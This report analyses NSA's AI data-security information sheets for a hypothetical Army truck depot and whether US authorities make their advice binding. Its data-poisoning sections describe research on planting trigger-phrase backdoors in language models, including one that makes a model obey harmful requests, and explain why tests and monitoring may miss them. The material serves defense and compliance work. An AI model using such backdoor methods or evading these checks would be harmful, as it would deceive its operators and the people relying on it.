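To counter split-view poisoning, NSA recommends that maintainers publish a hash of every item and that users discard any item that doesn't match its hash. Six of the datasets in the study added hashes after the researchers warned their maintainers. However, this check can discard a lot of data. Of 3.3 million images in one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Website owners had probably just resized or recompressed most of the other images still online, but the check rejects those too. As with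 model files, it also misses tampering that took place before anyone computed the hash.

For sites like Wikipedia, NSA recommends copying articles in random order or holding edits for review before releasing a snapshot. Carlini and colleagues calculated that waiting a day instead of five minutes would raise the share of bad edits that editors catch from 50% to 90%.

Data crawled from the open web has no trusted original to compare it with. Developers can choose to accept only items that appear on many different sites, which forces an attacker to poison many of them. NSA advises organizations that cannot check crawled data properly not to use it for now. An office that buys a language model can't really follow this advice, since developers usually train such models on large amounts of web text.

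It is hard to tell how often attackers poison data. Carlini and colleagues searched two datasets for signs of split-view poisoning and found none. The Australian Cyber Security Centre says joint reporting on AI data security has confirmed poisoning by adversaries. If that refers to the 2025 sheet, the claim is overstated, because the sheet describes methods but no actual incident.

### Maliciously modified data

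NSA's second risk area, maliciously modified data, also includes problems that can arise by accident, such as duplicate records, missing descriptions of the data and samples that don't represent the real world. If a depot's records list one truck's brake failure forty times, a model trained on them may overestimate how common the fault is.

The main defenses against deliberate poisoning are to remove unusual data points before training, protect the training process from tampering, and combine several models so that one bad model doesn't determine the result. Combining models helps less if they were all trained on data from the same poisoned source.

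NSA relied partly on NIST's 2023 classification of attacks on machine learning. Hamin and four co-authors (2026) have drafted a new edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which is open for comment until December 18, 2026. A package that uses NIST's names for attacks should state which edition it follows.

### Can clean data outnumber the poison?

One remedy for poisoning by false information is to add more training data. NSA explains that enough clean examples, including artificial variations of existing ones, can outnumber the poisoned examples so that the model "forgets" them. This works only during training and only if the poisoned examples are "small in number".

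Five months later, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic, the Alan Turing Institute and two universities published the largest test of this idea up to then, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025). They trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. To plant a backdoor that a particular phrase would trigger, they added 100, 250 or 500 documents to each training set. In each of these documents, the phrase preceded gibberish.

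The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 on models of every size tested, although the largest was trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

The result was similar for fine-tuning, the further training that an organization like the depot might do itself. The researchers trained an existing model to obey harmful requests whenever a trigger was present. Whether the attack worked depended largely on the number of poisoned examples, and raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

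The condition in the guidance therefore does not make the advice safe. By any ordinary standard, 250 poisoned documents is a small number, yet the attack succeeded even though clean text vastly outnumbered them. NSA's advice does fit earlier studies, which mostly assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data. Under that assumption, adding clean data would help.

Souly and colleagues tested simple backdoors in models far smaller than today's leading ones, and they did not test whether a backdoor planted early survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. Continued training on clean data alone slowly weakened one backdoor, so clean data may help more when it follows the poisoned data than when it is mixed in. The researchers drew no firm conclusion about how long a backdoor lasts.

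Dilution does help against an attacker who wants to make a model worse in general. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, compared models trained on partly corrupted text with otherwise identical models trained on clean text. They measured how much worse the corrupted models predicted ordinary text and found that the damage, Δ, roughly followed

Δ ≈ C ε^a

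where ε is the poisoned share of the data and C and a are constants fitted to the results. If a developer doubles the dataset using only clean text, ε halves and the damage falls by a factor of 2^a. Even some hidden manipulation depends on the poisoned share, as Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026), in *Phantom Transfer*, found for an attack that survived every data filter they tried, which led them to recommend provenance checks and audits of the finished model.

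The depot should therefore not count extra data as a defense against backdoors. Backdoors are probably the greater worry for a military system, because a backdoored model can pass every ordinary test, whereas those tests will catch a model that has become worse at everything. It makes more sense to control who can add records and to sign each batch, since an attacker may need only a few hundred records to plant a backdoor.

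### Telling drift from an attack

Data drift occurs when the data a system receives in use gradually stops resembling its training data. If the depot's trucks move from Germany to a desert, a model that predicts brake wear will become less accurate even if no one has done anything wrong. NSA recommends monitoring inputs and outputs, comparing them statistically with the training data, and retraining regularly on current data.

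According to the guidance, slow changes are more likely to be drift, while abrupt, dramatic ones are more likely to be poisoning, because attackers often want large effects quickly.

Harmless changes can also be abrupt. One of NSA's examples of drift is a data feed that switches from miles to kilometers. If a software update did this to a truck depot's mileage data, every truck would appear the next morning to have traveled about 60% farther than it had, and the brake model would recommend replacing half the fleet's pads. Because the change was sudden, the rule would treat it as a sign of an attack.

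An attacker who alters data gradually is more dangerous because there is no abrupt change to detect. Suppose an insider changes a few maintenance records each week so that brake pads seem to last slightly longer than they do. The model may appear as accurate as before, because the depot checks its predictions against the same false records. Regular retraining, the usual remedy for drift, would then fit the model to those records.

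NSA and its partners knew about this kind of attacker. Elsewhere in the sheet, NSA warns that subtle edits that look valid to human reviewers are harder to defend against, and Carlini and colleagues had described attackers who introduce such changes over time. The rule for drift reflects neither warning. It also doesn't help detect a backdoor, because the inputs and outputs look normal until somebody uses the trigger.

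The speed of a change still helps the depot decide how urgently to investigate. To find the cause, the depot should check its provenance records, which would show that the kilometers arrived with a particular software release, or that one account had edited brake records every Thursday for a year. The depot should also test each retrained model against both the original version and the latest one, since a long series of small changes can pass every comparison with the latest version. The depot should protect its test data too. The Australian Cyber Security Centre warns that such a comparison is invalid if someone has also poisoned the reference data.

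### When a supplier will not vouch for its data

Most program offices will get a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that others build on, and will never see its training data. NSA wants the developers of these models to give assurances about their data and sources, and to certify that the training data contained nothing known to be compromised. It advises buyers to strongly consider requiring a formal certification, and to be cautious about any model that comes without these assurances.

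The word "known" greatly weakens the certificate, because a developer that never looked for poisoned data can truthfully certify that it knows of none. NSA also acknowledges that nobody can yet prescribe precise methods for filtering web-scale data. It says suppliers would ideally describe their filtering methods and provide evidence, such as test results, that those methods work. The depot would learn more from that evidence than from a signed statement, and it could ask what kinds of poison the supplier looked for, how much it found and who did the checking.

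Some suppliers will refuse, perhaps because they consider their data a trade secret or fear copyright claims. With a free open-weight model, the depot may have nobody to ask. It can choose another model, or try to get the assurance into a contract if there is one. If it still wants the model, the Australian Cyber Security Centre recommends several measures that do not require a certificate, though each covers only part of the problem:

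- An AI bill of materials lists a model's components and the sources of its training data. The depot can use it to rule out a source it distrusts, but a listed source may still contain poison.
- File formats that cannot run code add to the protection that isolated testing gives against malware in the model file, but neither measure stops a trained-in backdoor.
- Performance tests, repeated over the model's life, can reveal poor or changing behavior. They will miss a backdoor unless a tester happens to use the trigger.
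- A registry of tested and approved versions keeps staff from installing an unchecked one.
- A reproducible build lets users assemble the model from its published components and confirm that the result matches. It depends on a developer willing to publish the components, and one that refuses to discuss its training data seldom will be.
- Monitoring of inputs and outputs may catch a backdoor when someone uses it, by which time the model has already given at least one bad answer.

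Even with all of these in place, the depot could not rule out a backdoor, and its security plan should state this. The depot can still limit the damage from a bad answer. If the assistant recommends a brake part, the parts database can check that the part fits the truck before a mechanic can order it. That check works whether the mistake came from an attacker, drift or an ordinary model error.

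## Which bodies can issue binding requirements for defense systems

The two sheets recommend several dozen actions to the depot. Whether the depot must take any of them depends on who published the advice and under what authority. The 2024 sheet includes some statements about its own status.

### The fine print in the 2024 sheet

NSA and its partners offer the information "as is", with no warranties or guarantees. They do not promise that the depot's model weights will be safe from theft, even if it follows every recommendation. But this disclaimer does not make the advice optional. If the Army ordered its depots to follow the sheet, they would have to do so.

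The executive summary offers more support to an owner who wants to omit a practice. It warns that the practices "may not be applicable to all environments" and that organizations should adapt them. An assessor therefore can't fail a system merely because it lacks one of the practices. But the warning doesn't excuse an owner who never considered the practice, because adapting it to a system requires working out what it would do there.

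The statement of purpose on the last page explains why the agencies wrote the sheet but leaves open whether any of them could enforce it. It refers to their responsibilities to "develop and issue cybersecurity specifications and mitigations", and a specification can be compulsory. However, the statement covers all seven agencies, and four of them are foreign. Britain's cyber agency, for example, cannot give orders to a US Army depot.

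The sheet also calls its operating practices "controls" and tells organizations to make sure they implement them. These are not SP 800-53 controls, and the imperative wording does not by itself make them binding, since most advice is written that way. In the conclusion, the agencies "advise" organizations to adopt strong security measures. The 2024 sheet does not identify officials who must act, cite legal authority or set a compliance date, as an order normally would.

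### Who can give orders

Congress gave the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) general charge of federal information security. Under 44 U.S.C. 3553(e), however, the Secretary of Defense takes over OMB's policy role for DoD systems that process information whose compromise would have a "debilitating impact" on the department's mission. The Director of National Intelligence has the same role for comparable intelligence systems. Under section 3557, the head of each agency that runs a national security system must protect it and follow the standards for such systems, as the President directs.

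President Trump cited section 3557 as part of his authority for the current rules, which are in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-12* (2026), signed on June 12 (Memorandum 12). With the statutes, it produces this division of powers:

| Who | What they can issue | Which systems it binds |
|---|---|---|
| The President | Executive orders and memoranda | Systems of the whole executive branch |
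| CNSS | Directives and standards | National security systems |
| NSA's Director, as National Manager | Emergency directives | National security systems under a substantial threat |
| The Secretary of Defense, usually through the DoD chief information officer | Instructions and memoranda | DoD systems |
| The military services | Their own regulations | Their own systems |
| CISA | Binding operational directives | Civilian systems that are not national security systems |

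The DoD chief information officer's office is responsible for Instruction 8510.01, which the depot must follow, and the chief information officer also represents the Secretary on CNSS. The Army can add requirements for its own systems, but it can't excuse a depot from requirements that CNSS or DoD has set.

The AI Security Center is not in the table because neither the statutes nor Memorandum 12 authorizes it to issue rules. The sheets can become binding only if a body in the table requires them or a system's own security requirements incorporate them, for instance through a control that refers to outside guidance.

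### Which systems count

CNSS and NSA's Director have authority over the depot only if its repair-manual assistant is a national security system. The assistant is one if it runs on a Secret network, because it then handles classified information.

The truck-parts database probably falls outside the definition of a national security system in 44 U.S.C. 3552. Besides classified systems, the definition covers systems used for intelligence, code-making, or command of forces or weapons, and systems "critical to the direct fulfillment" of military or intelligence missions. Congress excluded routine business applications, such as logistics, from that last group.

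The White House used a wider definition in Memorandum 12, which adds the DoD and intelligence systems described in section 3553(e). Altering a single depot's parts list would hardly have the debilitating effect on DoD's mission that the section describes, but altering a database that told the whole Army which trucks it could repair during a war might. President Biden's earlier *National Security Memorandum/NSM-8* (2022) gives some support for a broader reading, because it described the added group as "all other" DoD and intelligence systems. President Trump kept the references to the statute but dropped those words, so an owner can't be certain that every DoD system is still included.

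DoD requires the CNSS baseline for all its systems, so the depot can choose its starting controls without knowing whether its system is a national security system. It will need to know if CNSS issues a directive on AI. The owner should therefore check whether the Army lists the system in the inventory of national security systems that every agency must now update each year.

### Why CISA's directives do not reach defense systems

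CISA can order civilian agencies to act, for example by setting a deadline for patching a flaw. Because it also helped write both AI sheets, a system owner might assume that they carry its authority.

CISA has not issued either NSA information sheet as a directive, and a directive would not apply to the most sensitive defense systems anyway. The power to issue directives belongs to the Secretary of Homeland Security, for whom CISA acts, and Congress excluded national security systems and the DoD and intelligence systems described in 44 U.S.C. 3553(e).

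The President's division of cyber defense work leaves little room in practice to argue that a minor DoD system, such as the parts database, falls outside that exclusion, although someone could argue this from the statute alone. His executive order of June 2, 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave three bodies 30 days to strengthen cyber defenses. It assigned national security systems to CNSS, DoD information systems to the Secretary of Defense, and "civilian Federal Government information systems" to CISA. Only CISA's part mentions binding operational directives.

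Under the White House's 2022 memorandum, NSA and Homeland Security had to exchange their directives immediately. Each then decided whether to adopt the other's requirements, and within seven days told the President's national security adviser what it had decided and why. A CISA requirement could therefore apply to defense systems only if NSA adopted it. President Trump ended this procedure when he rescinded the memorandum. CISA's director can now recommend an adviser to the members of CNSS, and NSA's Director may still work with CISA.

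If CISA required a hash check of every AI model file, a civilian department would have to comply on its ordinary systems, but the depot would not unless CNSS, DoD or the Army issued a similar order. The department's classified network would also be exempt, because the exclusion depends on the system. CNSS sets the rules for that network, and OMB checks that the department follows them.

### What Memorandum 12 changed

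In section 2(a), the President rescinded the two documents that had defined NSA's role, the 2022 memorandum NSM-8 and the directive it supplemented, National Security Directive 42 of 1990 (NSD-42). A security plan that cites either as current authority is out of date.

Section 3(a) re-established CNSS with four members: the Secretary of Defense, the Director of National Intelligence, the Director of OMB and the Director of NSA. Each acts through a chief information officer or, for NSA, the Deputy National Manager. A member of the National Security Council staff chairs the committee. NSA supplies the permanent staff, which gives it a good deal of influence over drafts, although the DoD and intelligence chief information officers oversee that staff. The White House memorandum has no voting rule, so it is unclear whether NSA could block a directive or push one through over another member's objection.

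The most important sentence for the depot is in section 3(c). Agencies with national security systems "shall comply with all directives and complementary standards issued by the CNSS". The accompanying White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) likewise refers to "binding security directives" for all owners and operators. (Anyone citing that fact sheet should note that it misdates Memorandum 11, the AI memorandum of June 2026, by a year.)

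Section 3(c)(i) lets CNSS respond to a known or reasonably suspected threat, vulnerability or risk by telling an agency to take "any lawful action" with a system. NSM-8 gave NSA's Director a similar power in almost the same words. President Biden's memorandum expressly included systems that others run for an agency, such as a model that a vendor hosts for the depot. President Trump's memorandum mentions them in the clause on NSA's emergency directives but not in the clause on CNSS. The omission may not matter, because section 3553(e) covers systems that contractors run for DoD. A law firm's analysis in the National Law Review also concluded that the memorandum applies to contractors that own or operate national security systems for an agency. The depot would still be wise to require compliance in the contract, since CNSS sends its directives to agency heads and a vendor may never see one.

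Section 3(c)(ii) makes NIST standards the default minimum for national security systems unless CNSS provides otherwise or has its own document on the subject. This changes little for the depot's choice of controls, because CNSS already has such a document, CNSSI 1253, which uses the NIST catalog. The default covers "standards", and much of NIST's AI work consists of voluntary frameworks and reports, such as its classification of attacks on machine learning, so not everything NIST publishes on AI becomes a requirement. The President did not say whether "standards" includes the special publications, which NIST treats as guidelines, but his reference to "NIST-prescribed baselines" suggests that he had at least some of them in mind.

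CNSS Policy 15, or interim guidance from NSA's Director, sets the commercial cryptographic standard for national security systems. If the depot signs its training data on a Secret network, it has to check that CNSS Policy 15 allows its signature method, even if the 2025 sheet suggests that method.

Section 5(a)(ii) lets NSA's Director issue emergency directives only when there is a substantial threat to the security of national security systems, or intelligence that an adversary is able and intends to target them. For example, if NSA learned that foreign hackers had planted a tampered copy of a popular open-weight model, the Director could order agencies to disconnect every system running it. Using this power to impose a list of good practices for AI would be much harder to justify, because most of them do not respond to any particular threat.

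Finally, section 6(b) set a timetable for dealing with older rules. CNSS had until September 10, 2026, to decide which of NSA's binding operational directives to keep and, where appropriate, move into its own directives. NSA's Director must then take steps to rescind the NSA versions. By the same date, CNSS had to review all its own policies, directives and instructions, including CNSSI 1253. It then has 90 days to rescind or harmonize the ones it identified for change, so the last changes are due on December 9, 2026, if the review took all the time allowed. An office submitting a package this winter should confirm that the edition of CNSSI 1253 it used is still in force.

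CNSS staff must maintain an authoritative portal of the committee's guidance that owners and operators can reach on unclassified, Secret and Top Secret systems. The depot should check this portal because a directive could be in force without appearing on any public website.

### NSA's powers before and after

| Subject | Under NSM-8 | Under Memorandum 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency directives | NSA's Director issues them | NSA's Director issues them |
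| Other binding directives | NSA's Director issues them, in coordination with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence | CNSS issues them |
| Exceptions for unusual missions | Agency heads grant them and notify NSA | No general procedure |
| Links between networks at different classification levels | NSA's Director runs the program and sets requirements | NSA's Director sets requirements through CNSS |
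| Incident reporting | NSA's Director sets the procedures with intelligence officials | NSA's Director makes recommendations, and CNSS updates its policies |

NSA has lost the power that would have been most useful for making AI advice compulsory. When the center published its information sheets in 2024 and 2025, the NSA Director could have ordered agencies to adopt some of the practices, after coordinating with the Secretary of Defense and the Director of National Intelligence. The Director would have had to identify a threat, vulnerability or risk, which would not have been difficult for AI. NSA's choice to publish information sheets instead is strong evidence that it meant them as advice.

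The emergency power, as worded, has become slightly broader. President Biden let NSA's Director act on a threat, vulnerability or "incident", and President Trump replaced "incident" with "risk". In 2022 the White House also required procedures that kept directives as short as practicable and limited their effect on operations, but Memorandum 12 has no equivalent requirement.

The loss of the exceptions procedure could affect an unusual AI system. Under NSM-8, the head of an agency could exempt a system that supported military operations if a requirement was impractical, as long as the agency explained the added risk to NSA. Now a system owner who cannot meet a CNSS directive has to rely on any exception CNSS included in it. The owner might also cite section 9 of the memorandum, which states that implementation measures shall not "impede the conduct or support" of DoD or intelligence activities.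 That sentence is broad enough that people could dispute how it applies, and it doesn't identify who would settle the dispute.

### Could NSA issue AI guidance as a standard?

Section 5(b)(ii) of Memorandum 12 requires NSA's Director to "review, approve, and publish standards related to the security of NSS" (national security systems). If AI security practices count as such standards, NSA might be able to issue a binding version of the sheets without going through CNSS.

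The clause's wording supports this reading because it refers to security in general. The next clause covers techniques and products related to "cybersecurity", which is also broader than encryption. Both clauses belong to a list of things the Director does as "cryptologic authority", but NSA defines cryptology broadly. In its press releases, it describes the field as encompassing both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity products and services. Under that definition, a standard for protecting model weights could be cryptologic work.

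On the narrower reading, the clause covers standards for codes, keys and related equipment, which most of the other items on the list also concern. In section 2(b)(ii), which summarizes the Director's role, the only minimum requirements that the Director provides alone are for "cryptology and cryptographic systems". Section 3(b)(i) assigns baseline cybersecurity requirements to CNSS. It would be odd for the President to move NSA's binding directives to a committee and, in the same document, let NSA impose general security rules by calling them standards.

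The narrower reading fits the memorandum better. Under that reading, NSA could still set requirements on some matters the AI advice covers, such as how to encrypt stored weights or sign training data, but not on two-person control or testing a new model version.

Even on the broad reading, the depot would not have to follow the existing sheets. Section 3(c) requires compliance with what CNSS issues, but the President did not impose a similar requirement for standards that NSA publishes under section 5(b)(ii). NSA would also have to publish the practices as a standard, which it has shown no sign of doing. On October 20, 2026, four months after the President signed Memorandum 12, NSA announced its new practices for AI incidents as another information sheet. It called them "particularly crucial" for people protecting national security systems, but only "strongly encouraged" organizations to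 adopt them.

### What Memorandum 11 ordered

A week before Memorandum 12, the President signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) (Memorandum 11), on the use of AI in national security. Its main aim is to speed up adoption, but it also orders three documents that could replace the sheets or make them binding.

- **Governance policy:** Section 3(c) gave CNSS and the Director of OMB 90 days, until September 3, 2026, to issue a policy on governing the use of AI in national security systems. It must include implementation and reporting requirements, and should be as consistent as is appropriate with the rules for civilian systems.
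- **Baseline security practices:** Section 5(e) gave the Director of National Intelligence, the Secretary of Defense and NSA's Director 120 days, until October 3, to develop a joint strategy for AI risk and guidance that "establishes baseline AI security practices". Four White House officials review both before publication.
- **Test methods:** Section 5(f) set the same deadline for the Secretary of Defense, acting through NSA's Director, and the Director of National Intelligence to submit standard methods for testing and evaluating AI. They include ways to verify that high-security AI systems conform to requirements.

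The governance policy is the most likely of the three to bind the depot, because CNSS is one of its issuers and Memorandum 12 requires agencies to comply with CNSS directives and standards. However, it addresses the use of AI and may contain few technical security measures.

The baseline practices overlap most with the sheets, and NSA's Director is responsible for both. NSA might naturally reuse advice such as isolating model weights and checking data with hashes. However, the President called for "implementation guidance", and the word "baseline" doesn't by itself make guidance compulsory. Section 3(e) of the memorandum requires agencies to update their policies after the guidance called for in section 3 is issued, but the baseline practices come from section 5. CNSS or the Secretary of Defense would probably have to adopt them separately to make them binding on defense systems.

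The test methods could help an assessor interpret the vague wording in the 2024 sheet. For example, a standard set of tests would make the instruction to "thoroughly test" a model much more specific. Some methods may stay classified, though, because the President ordered publication only "where appropriate".

No public version of any of the three documents is known as of early December 2026, but this is only weak evidence that they don't exist. The officials may have met the October deadline by finishing drafts that the White House is still reviewing, and CNSS can distribute a policy without posting it. It is therefore not publicly known what the documents say, if anything, about the two sheets. Searches for them may need to include "super intelligence" as well as "artificial intelligence", because an executive order changed the term on September 29, between the two deadlines, according to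 *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'* (Compton, 2026).

The memorandum already imposes one requirement that affects AI security. Under section 2(c), national security organizations must ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system they depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. If a vendor could replace the model behind the depot's assistant without notice, the depot would be ignoring the 2024 sheet's advice on evaluating new versions and might also be breaching the President's policy. The law firm Crowell & Moring predicted in a note to clients, *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026), that agencies would turn policies like this one into contract requirements.

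Memorandum 11 mentions the AI Security Center only once, in Section 4(c). Under that section, NSA's Director must work through the center, alongside other departments, to develop partnerships with willing companies to help secure advanced AI. These partnerships may include joint exercises and sharing threat intelligence. This expands the center's work but does not give it the power to set rules.

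### The defense authorization acts

Congress has also ordered AI security rules in its annual defense policy laws. Section 1512 of the 2026 act, signed on December 18, 2025, gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days, until June 16, 2026, to develop and implement a department-wide policy, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*. The policy must address risks such as data poisoning, jailbreaks and unauthorized access, and build on existing cybersecurity frameworks, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act*. Section 1513 requires a security framework for AI that DoD buys. Ferraro, Growley and colleagues (2026) noted in *CMMC for AI?* that DoD must also write this framework into its acquisition regulations, which would let it bind vendors through their contracts. The 2027 bill could add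 more. A draft from the House Armed Services Committee included a program for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities (section 1501) and a framework for deploying AI models rapidly (section 1512, unrelated to section 1512 of the 2026 act). The full committee approved its bill on June 4, 2026, according to Roll Call's *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee* (2026), and the numbering may have changed since. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Defense, 2027* still cited the authorization by its Senate bill number, S. 4784, which suggests that it had not yet become law. Until the 2027 authorization becomes law, only the 2026 provisions can support a requirement in the depot's package.

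## How advice becomes a requirement for a particular system

Neither sheet binds DoD systems in general, but the depot may still have to follow parts of them. A control in its baseline may refer to outside guidance, or its security plan may commit it to a practice that NSA recommends. The authorizing official, the Army or a contract can also impose one. The source of the requirement determines who can grant an exception and what the assessor will check.

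### CM-6 and configuration guides

Two controls in SP 800-53, CM-6 (configuration settings) and SI-5 (alerts, advisories and directives), refer to outside security guidance. CM-6 is the better basis for arguing that the sheets are mandatory.

A configuration setting is anything an administrator can change in hardware or software that affects security, such as which network ports are open or who may write to a folder. Under CM-6, the organization chooses settings that reflect "the most restrictive mode consistent with operational requirements", according to myctrl.tools' *CM-6*, a third-party copy of the control. It bases them on "common secure configurations" and fills in a blank in the control's text to name the ones it uses. It then applies the settings, approves any deviations and monitors changes.

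The depot must use the value that DoD publishes on the Knowledge Service, its official website for the authorization procedure. The site requires a government login, so a program office can look up the current value for CM-6, but the value is not public. Several public documents show what the value might include.

The Department of Defense's Instruction 8500.01, *Cybersecurity* (2014), requires the heads of components to ensure that all their IT complies with "applicable STIGs, security configuration guides, and SRGs". DoD amended the instruction in 2019, and it was still on CSIAC's policy chart in November 2025. STIGs and SRGs (security requirements guides) both come from the Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA). Each STIG is an implementation guide for one product and version, while each SRG covers a whole type of technology, such as databases. The requirement does not mention NSA,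 but elsewhere the instruction makes NSA's Director responsible for issuing security configuration guides, so the requirement almost certainly includes NSA's guides.

The 2014 edition of CNSS Instruction 1253 filled the blank in CM-6 with "organizationally approved guides such as DoD SRGs, STIGs, or NSA SCGs" (security configuration guides). But CNSS's *Categorization and Control Selection for National Security Systems* (2022) replaced that edition, so a package should not cite the 2014 value as current. DISA named "NSA configuration guides" beside STIGs in *SRG-OS-000480-GPOS-00227*, a requirement for operating systems that is available online in an archived version. DoD's values for cloud providers, as listed on myctrl.tools, start with STIGs and do not mention NSA.

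### Are the sheets configuration guides?

Someone who wanted to show that the sheets are mandatory could argue as follows:

1. The depot's system must satisfy CM-6, because the control is in its baseline.
2. Under CM-6 and Instruction 8500.01, the system's settings must follow the applicable configuration guides.
3. Those guides include NSA's.
4. The 2024 and 2025 sheets are NSA configuration guides.
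5. The depot must therefore follow both sheets, or have the authorizing official approve an exception.

The first three steps are fairly well supported. The fourth is the weakest, but there are two arguments for it. Some of the advice in the 2024 sheet concerns settings, such as disabling communication hardware that the storage for model weights does not need. DISA's requirement for operating systems also uses the broad phrase "security configuration or implementation guidance", which could cover a document on deploying AI securely.

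Instruction 8500.01 has NSA issue specifications for configuring security products, and NIST's *Security Configuration Settings* likewise describes settings that organizations apply to commercial products. Neither sheet gives settings for any product. An assessor can compare each setting on a server with the value a STIG requires, but the 2024 sheet provides no such value for most of its advice, including the instruction to "thoroughly test" a modified model.

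Like the sheets, SRGs do not cover particular products, yet DoD systems must comply with them. But DISA divides an SRG into separate requirements that an assessor can check, and the sheets have nothing comparable. The requirement for operating systems has its own identifier, a severity rating of medium, instructions for the check and a fix. DISA instructs the assessor that "this is a finding" if the operating system does not follow the guidance. The broad phrase in this requirement also applies only to operating systems, so at most it would cover the server that runs the depot's language model, not the model itself.

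General advice from NSA should not count as a configuration guide. If it did, every information sheet NSA has published would bind every DoD system to which it applied, and NSA would have had no reason to "encourage" system owners to adopt the 2025 practices.

The sheets are therefore probably not configuration guides, so an assessor should not record a CM-6 finding just because the depot lacks a practice from one of them. To be certain, an owner can check whether the current value on the Knowledge Service includes information sheets.

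CM-6 can still make some of the same measures compulsory. The depot's assistant runs on a server with an operating system and probably a database and a web server. If a DISA STIG for one of these products requires administrators to use multifactor authentication, the depot must require it too, whatever the status of NSA's advice. Only the authorizing official can approve an exception, and the depot must document it.

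When software has no STIG, as with a new program for running language models, DoD has typically worked down a list of substitutes. DISA's *Application Security and Development STIG*, a question-and-answer page archived in 2016, allowed offices to deploy such software if the mission needed it and the approving official agreed. They were to use an SRG if one applied, and otherwise follow industry or vendor recommendations. CNSS's 2014 list of substitutes began with commercially accepted practices, followed by independent test results and vendor literature. Cloud providers turn to benchmarks from the nonprofit Center for Internet Security before writing their own baselines.

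The depot could fill such a gap with the 2024 sheet. The sheet would then bind the system because the depot chose it and recorded the choice in its security plan.

### SI-5: advisories and directives

SI-5 has four parts, according to myctrl.tools' *Security Alerts, Advisories, And Directives*. The organization must:

- receive alerts, advisories and directives from outside bodies that it names
- issue its own when necessary
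- pass them on to the people or groups it has chosen
- carry out directives on time, or tell the issuer how far it falls short

Only the last part of SI-5 requires the organization to follow a document's instructions, and it applies only to directives. According to NIST's explanation of the control, which appears in the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *SI-5*, CISA issues alerts and advisories to keep agencies aware of threats, while directives come from OMB or other organizations with the authority to issue them. The AI Security Center does not have that authority.

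The duty to receive and circulate alerts and advisories probably does apply. In 2014 CNSS required organizations to receive alerts from at least US-CERT, a federal response team whose work CISA has since taken over. CISA announced the 2024 sheet in an alert. If the depot has named CISA as a source, it should be able to show that the alert reached the right people. An assessor could ask for the distribution list and a dated message, then ask the system's security manager whether the message arrived. If it did not, the failure to circulate the alert is an SI-5 finding. The depot can still decide against two-person control of the weights after the manager reads the sheet without incurring an SI-5 finding. One could argue that an information sheet is not an advisory, but forwarding it takes little time.

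SI-5 allows an organization to report noncompliance with a directive, but the report does not waive the directive. Suppose CNSS ordered agencies to encrypt stored model weights by June, and the Army reported that the depot would not finish until September. The depot would satisfy SI-5 but would still breach the directive unless CNSS granted an exception or had already allowed for one.

A document called an alert or a bulletin can still be a directive. Instruction 8500.01 requires components to carry out the mitigations that US Cyber Command, which directs the defense of DoD's networks, imposes by orders "or other directives such as alerts and bulletins". If Cyber Command issued an alert requiring every component to move model weights into a restricted network zone, as the 2024 sheet recommends, the depot would have to do it. One officer has traditionally led both NSA and Cyber Command, so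 the owner should check which organization issued a message rather than rely on the signer's name.

### The security plan

The depot can also make a recommendation binding on itself by including it in its security plan. Once the authorizing official has approved the plan, the assessor tests the system against it. If the plan requires two-person control of the model weights and one administrator can open them alone, the assessor records a finding, even though NSA only recommended the practice.

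A practice can enter the plan in several ways. The owner can add a control during tailoring, fill in a blank in an existing one, or describe the practice as the way the system meets a control. The wording largely determines how much the depot has promised:

| Wording in the plan | What it commits the depot to |
|---|---|
| The 2024 sheet appears in the list of references | Nothing |
| "The owner will consider the 2024 sheet" | A record that the owner considered it |
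| "The system complies with the 2024 sheet" | Every practice that applies, including those too vague to test |
| "Two administrators must sign in before anyone can open, copy or replace the weights" | One practice that an assessor can test |

The third wording leaves the assessor to interpret dozens of practices, and the depot can be out of compliance with one that nobody there ever discussed. It is still tempting because it is short and sounds thorough.

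DoD's assessment procedures make an unmet commitment hard to overlook. *CCI CA*, an unofficial copy that seems to follow the previous revision of SP 800-53, requires the assessment report to give the status of every control and the specific deficiencies of each one that fails. The procedures also require an office that uses its own tests instead of those on the Knowledge Service to document those tests, which the assessor then examines. An AI practice may well have no ready-made test, so the owner should write one when making the commitment.

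Under these procedures, assessors also test technical controls every year and the other controls over three years. If the depot adds a practice to impress the assessor the first time, assessors will therefore test it again later.

The owner can withdraw a promise by revising the plan, giving reasons and getting the authorizing official's approval. If two-person control proves unworkable on the night shift, the depot should get the plan revised before changing the practice. Otherwise the assessor will record a departure from the plan, even if the new arrangement is just as safe.

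The owner has less freedom with requirements set at a higher level. DoD requires its components to use the overlays on the Knowledge Service and the assigned values. DoD's chief information security officer must also incorporate the "cyber operational risk tolerances" of Cyber Command and NSA into authorization baselines where they apply. NSA's views on AI could therefore enter the depot's plan through a DoD baseline that does not mention the sheets.

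### Conditions on an authorization

If the plan omits a practice the authorizing official wants, the official can return the plan or grant the ATO on condition that the depot adopts the practice. The requirement then comes from the authorization decision document. The official does not need a rule making the sheet mandatory, because it is the official's job to decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

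Suppose the official worries that a disloyal administrator could copy the weights of a model the depot trained on its own repair records. The ATO might require that by March 1 no single administrator can open the weights, and an assessor could test this the next day by trying to open them. A condition to "follow the 2024 sheet as far as practicable" would be much harder to check, because the depot and the assessor could disagree about whether almost any of the practices is practicable.

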